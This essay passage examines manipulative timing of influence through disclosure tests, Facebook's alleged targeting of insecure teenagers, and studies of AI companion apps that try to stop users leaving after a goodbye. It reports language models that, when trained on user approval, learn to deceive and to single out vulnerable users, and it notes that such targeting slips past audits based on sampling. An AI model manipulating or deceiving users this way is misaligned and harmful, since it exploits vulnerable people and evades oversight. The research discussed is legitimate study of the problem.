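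The third result would not be conclusive, because someone who expects to lose her heating might sensibly ignore a difference of £18. That explanation would become much less plausible if many of the same customers cancelled the next day.

### Stating the reason

The experiments so far show how timing affects people's choices. Another test is whether the influence would still work if the influencer stated the reason for it. Dowding and Oprea propose this "hypothetical disclosure test" in *Economics and Philosophy* to measure how manipulative an influence is. Breakey's sunlight test is similar, but an influence either passes or fails it. A measure of degree suits timing better, because disclosure will put off some customers but not others.

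The bank can run this test on real customers by adding the extra line from Disclosed to half of its late offers. Some customers will dislike the line at any hour, so the bank should also add it to half of the morning offers. Suppose acceptances at night fall from 100 to 70 per thousand and acceptances in the morning fall from 40 to 38. The timing effect then shrinks from 60 to 32, so a little under half of it depended on the bank leaving the line out.

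The remaining 32 acceptances don't clear the bank of manipulation, since those customers may have been too tired to use the warning. The price comparison could help show whether they were. In Needed, by contrast, stating the reason would probably raise acceptances, because "your supplier adds £40 at midnight" is a reason to borrow.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a disclosure test on manipulative chatbots. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a language model with a hidden, harmful objective. Some used an interface called DISARM, which labelled manipulative messages, explained the tactics and revealed the incentives behind them. The beliefs of people who used DISARM moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without it.

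This is encouraging for disclosure, but we learn less from it about Mara's case. The interface was built to detect tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority, so the model was doing more than supplying accurate information, and the experiment didn't vary the timing or put anyone under strain. The warnings also came from a separate source that called the messages manipulative, and a bank explaining its own schedule would probably be less blunt. Every participant talked to a manipulative model, so we can't tell whether the same labels would have turned people against an honest one.

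An earlier stage of the project is more relevant to a tired person. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype and found that they noticed short labels attached to the messages but rarely used a panel listing every tactic so far, which several found overwhelming. Someone trying to pay a bill at midnight might read even less. A disclosure test that puts the reason behind a link or in a long notice may therefore show only that nobody read the reason.

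### Teenagers who felt insecure

The best-known allegation about emotional timing concerns Facebook. On 1 May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page document about how advertisers could reach young people, some only 14, at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". Facebook confirmed that the document was real, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). Press Gazette reported that Facebook had prepared it for an Australian bank. Cabulea's *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (2017) put the number of young people in the data at over six million.

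According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and other activity when young people felt stressed, anxious, useless or a failure. The company answered in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said that a researcher had analyzed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. It also admitted that the work had not gone through its usual review.

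Susser and colleagues point out that this reply did not deny that the company's insights could be used to influence vulnerable teenagers. Aggregated data may be enough for that. According to WARC, the document also described a weekly pattern in which young people spent Monday to Thursday building confidence and the weekend broadcasting their achievements. An advertiser who knew this could time an ad for a Tuesday without learning anything about a particular teenager, though this would be much cruder than tracking one person's mood.

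Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017, made a stronger allegation to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, she testified that the company identified when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless and told advertisers that this was a good time to reach them. If a girl deleted a selfie, for example, she said it was a good moment to show her a beauty product. Her account contradicts the company's, because aggregated data can't show that a particular girl has just deleted a photograph.

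Wynn-Williams (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, added that such targeting was widespread while she worked at the company. She cited a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, and 2016 marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions". Both show that the company was interested in emotions, but not that it sold access to teenagers at their lowest moments.

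In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Grassley (2025) quoted messages between Facebook staff about how to answer the 2017 article. Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people based on insecurity or how they felt. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." The public denial therefore looks more confident than the staff were in private, but their inability to rule out such targeting doesn't mean they knew it had happened.

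Meta, as the company is now called, has continued to cite its 2017 statement. In a later letter, senators noted that Meta had not disputed the messages' accuracy, according to Highland County Press' *Senators demand answers on Meta's targeting of children*. The senators also cited a draft presentation about a 2014 Facebook study of the emotional behaviour of people aged 13 to 24, including which emotional triggers made them spread content about brands. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained in March that Meta had still not fully answered the questions from the previous April.

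Three claims are easily confused: that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure, that it let advertisers act on this, and that the advertisers sold more as a result. The leaked document supports the first, at least as a claim the company made to a client. The second rests mainly on Wynn-Williams's testimony, which the staff messages make somewhat more credible. Her only support for the third was advertisers' general belief that people who feel bad about themselves are more likely to buy.

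This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of timing. It also doesn't show whether the advertisements were true, although a beauty advertisement could be accurate and still reach a girl just after she had deleted her picture. To measure the effect, Meta would have to show some people an advertisement at such a moment and others the same one a day later. Doing that to a 13-year-old would be hard to justify, but records of past campaigns might contain accidental delays.

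### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says she is leaving. Software can easily detect a goodbye without sensors. In two sets of conversations with companion apps or similar chatbots, about 12% contained a goodbye, and in a third set 23% did. The more messages people had exchanged, the more likely they were to say goodbye.

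The researchers tested six popular apps, collecting 200 replies from each. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In a manipulative reply, the companion might tell the user that she was leaving too soon or carry on as if she had not said goodbye. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none.

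To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The third column below is a judgement about the wording, not a result of the experiment.

| The companion's reply | Further messages, on average | Could it be true? | Further seconds, on average |
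|---|---|---|---|
| Wished the person a calm day | 0.23 | yes | 16 |
| Said it existed only for the person and needed them | 0.93 | no | 42 |
| Protested that they had only just started to get to know each other | 0.98 | roughly | 43 |
| Complained that it had not had an answer | 1.46 | only if it had asked something | 55 |
| Wrote that it was grabbing the person's arm | 1.59 | no | 63 |
| Said it wanted to say one more thing | 3.60 | yes, if it then said something | 98 |

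The most effective reply was therefore one that could have been true. It was also accurate but incomplete, since it worked by withholding the rest of what the companion had to say. If the reply had included that information, people would have had less reason to stay.

Counting messages has the same weakness as counting acceptances. The companion's replies kept people talking, but often not because they had changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once more, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and some were telling the companion off. People who received the "one more thing" reply were more often curious, and on average they stayed for little more than a minute and a half.

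The design isolates the effect of the reply's wording but not its timing, because everyone received the reply straight after saying goodbye. A later experiment with 1,160 people varied the length of the conversation, and the "one more thing" reply worked about as well after 5 minutes as after 15. That suggests the reply can work without a long relationship, but this experiment didn't isolate timing either, because the reply always followed a goodbye.

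It is also unclear whether the participants were under strain. They weren't exhausted or upset, and they said goodbye because the experiment told them to. The researchers describe the goodbye as a moment of high vulnerability, and the politeness of many replies gives this some support, since it is awkward to walk away from someone who has just spoken to you. But that politeness is better understood as what Barnhill calls a contextual weakness.

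An experiment on timing would need an offer that a companion app could make at any point, such as a true and complete description of a paid subscription. The app could show it to half of its users just after they say goodbye and to the other half five minutes into the conversation. If more people in the goodbye group subscribed and then cancelled the next day, discomfort at leaving might have led them to subscribe. Users who are leaving would also have less time to read the terms, so the app should let both groups return to the offer later.

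In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and gave their opinion of it. They found "one more thing" more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to leave the app, warn others or hold the company legally liable. They reacted far more strongly to the companion that claimed to need the user and the one that grabbed the user's arm. A company that relied on complaints to find its manipulative messages would probably miss the one that worked best.

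### Models that learn whom to target

The companion experiment used fixed replies, but a model can also learn which people are susceptible. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get that approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

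This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and would otherwise typically see two or three. A system that behaved badly only on a customer's worst evenings would also be hard to find. If those made up 2% of the evenings on which it wrote to her, and strain raised her acceptance rate by 6 percentage points on those evenings, her average rate would rise by only 0.12 points. An auditor therefore has to compare bad evenings with ordinary ones.

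The result is two years old and is about simulated people, but later work has used real ones. Smith and colleagues describe a study by Sabour and others in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. They also describe experiments in which Shen and others found that such chatbots could change people's beliefs in the short term during ordinary conversations about advice. These findings make the simulated result harder to dismiss as an artefact, though they concern models that were given objectives, not models that learned from approval whom to target.

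None of this isolates timing. Williams and Carroll showed that models can learn whom to manipulate rather than when, and their models were free to deceive. A closer test of the Learned version would restrict the model to true and complete offers and let it choose only when to send them. Each simulated customer would sometimes accept an offer on a bad evening that she would refuse on a calm one. If the model learned to wait for bad evenings, we would know that rewarding acceptances can produce the bank's conduct without any misleading statements. We would still need an experiment on real customers to find out how much they lose by it.

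### Advertisements inside a conversation

A chatbot that carries advertisements combines several of these problems. People tell it how they feel, so it can guess that a user is upset without a sensor and place an offer directly below her words. The company that runs it may also have a reason to keep her talking. Three of the companion apps in the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, carried advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues tested them. Their rates of manipulative replies were 59%, 57% and 13.5%, compared with 31% for Replika and 26.5% for Character.ai, neither of which carried advertisements. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, since Chai had the lowest rate of these five and companies that sell subscriptions also benefit when people stay.

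These figures cover what the companions said to keep people talking, not the advertisements. To test an advertisement, a company would again hold the wording fixed and vary the delay, but in a conversation the delay can also make the advertisement less relevant. Suppose a woman writes that she hasn't slept for three nights, and the chatbot shows her an accurate advertisement for a £900 mattress. She may buy it because she is exhausted or because mattresses are on her mind. If the company waits until her next conversation, she may be less tired, but she may also be thinking about train tickets instead of mattresses.

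One solution is to show everyone the mattress right away but randomly assign who can buy it immediately and who must wait until the next morning, when the chatbot shows the advertisement again under the original conversation. Both groups see the advertisement when it is relevant and differ only in when they can buy. If the second group buys far fewer mattresses, and the first returns far more of them, the company has good evidence that its sales depended on customers' exhaustion.

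Policies on such advertisements could depend on either the subject of the conversation or the user's condition. A rule against advertising in conversations about health or bereavement is easy to check, and it would block the mattress advertisement for the woman who can't sleep. It would not protect someone who asks for a quick recipe at midnight, mentions that she has been crying since lunch, and sees a truthful advertisement for credit below the recipe.
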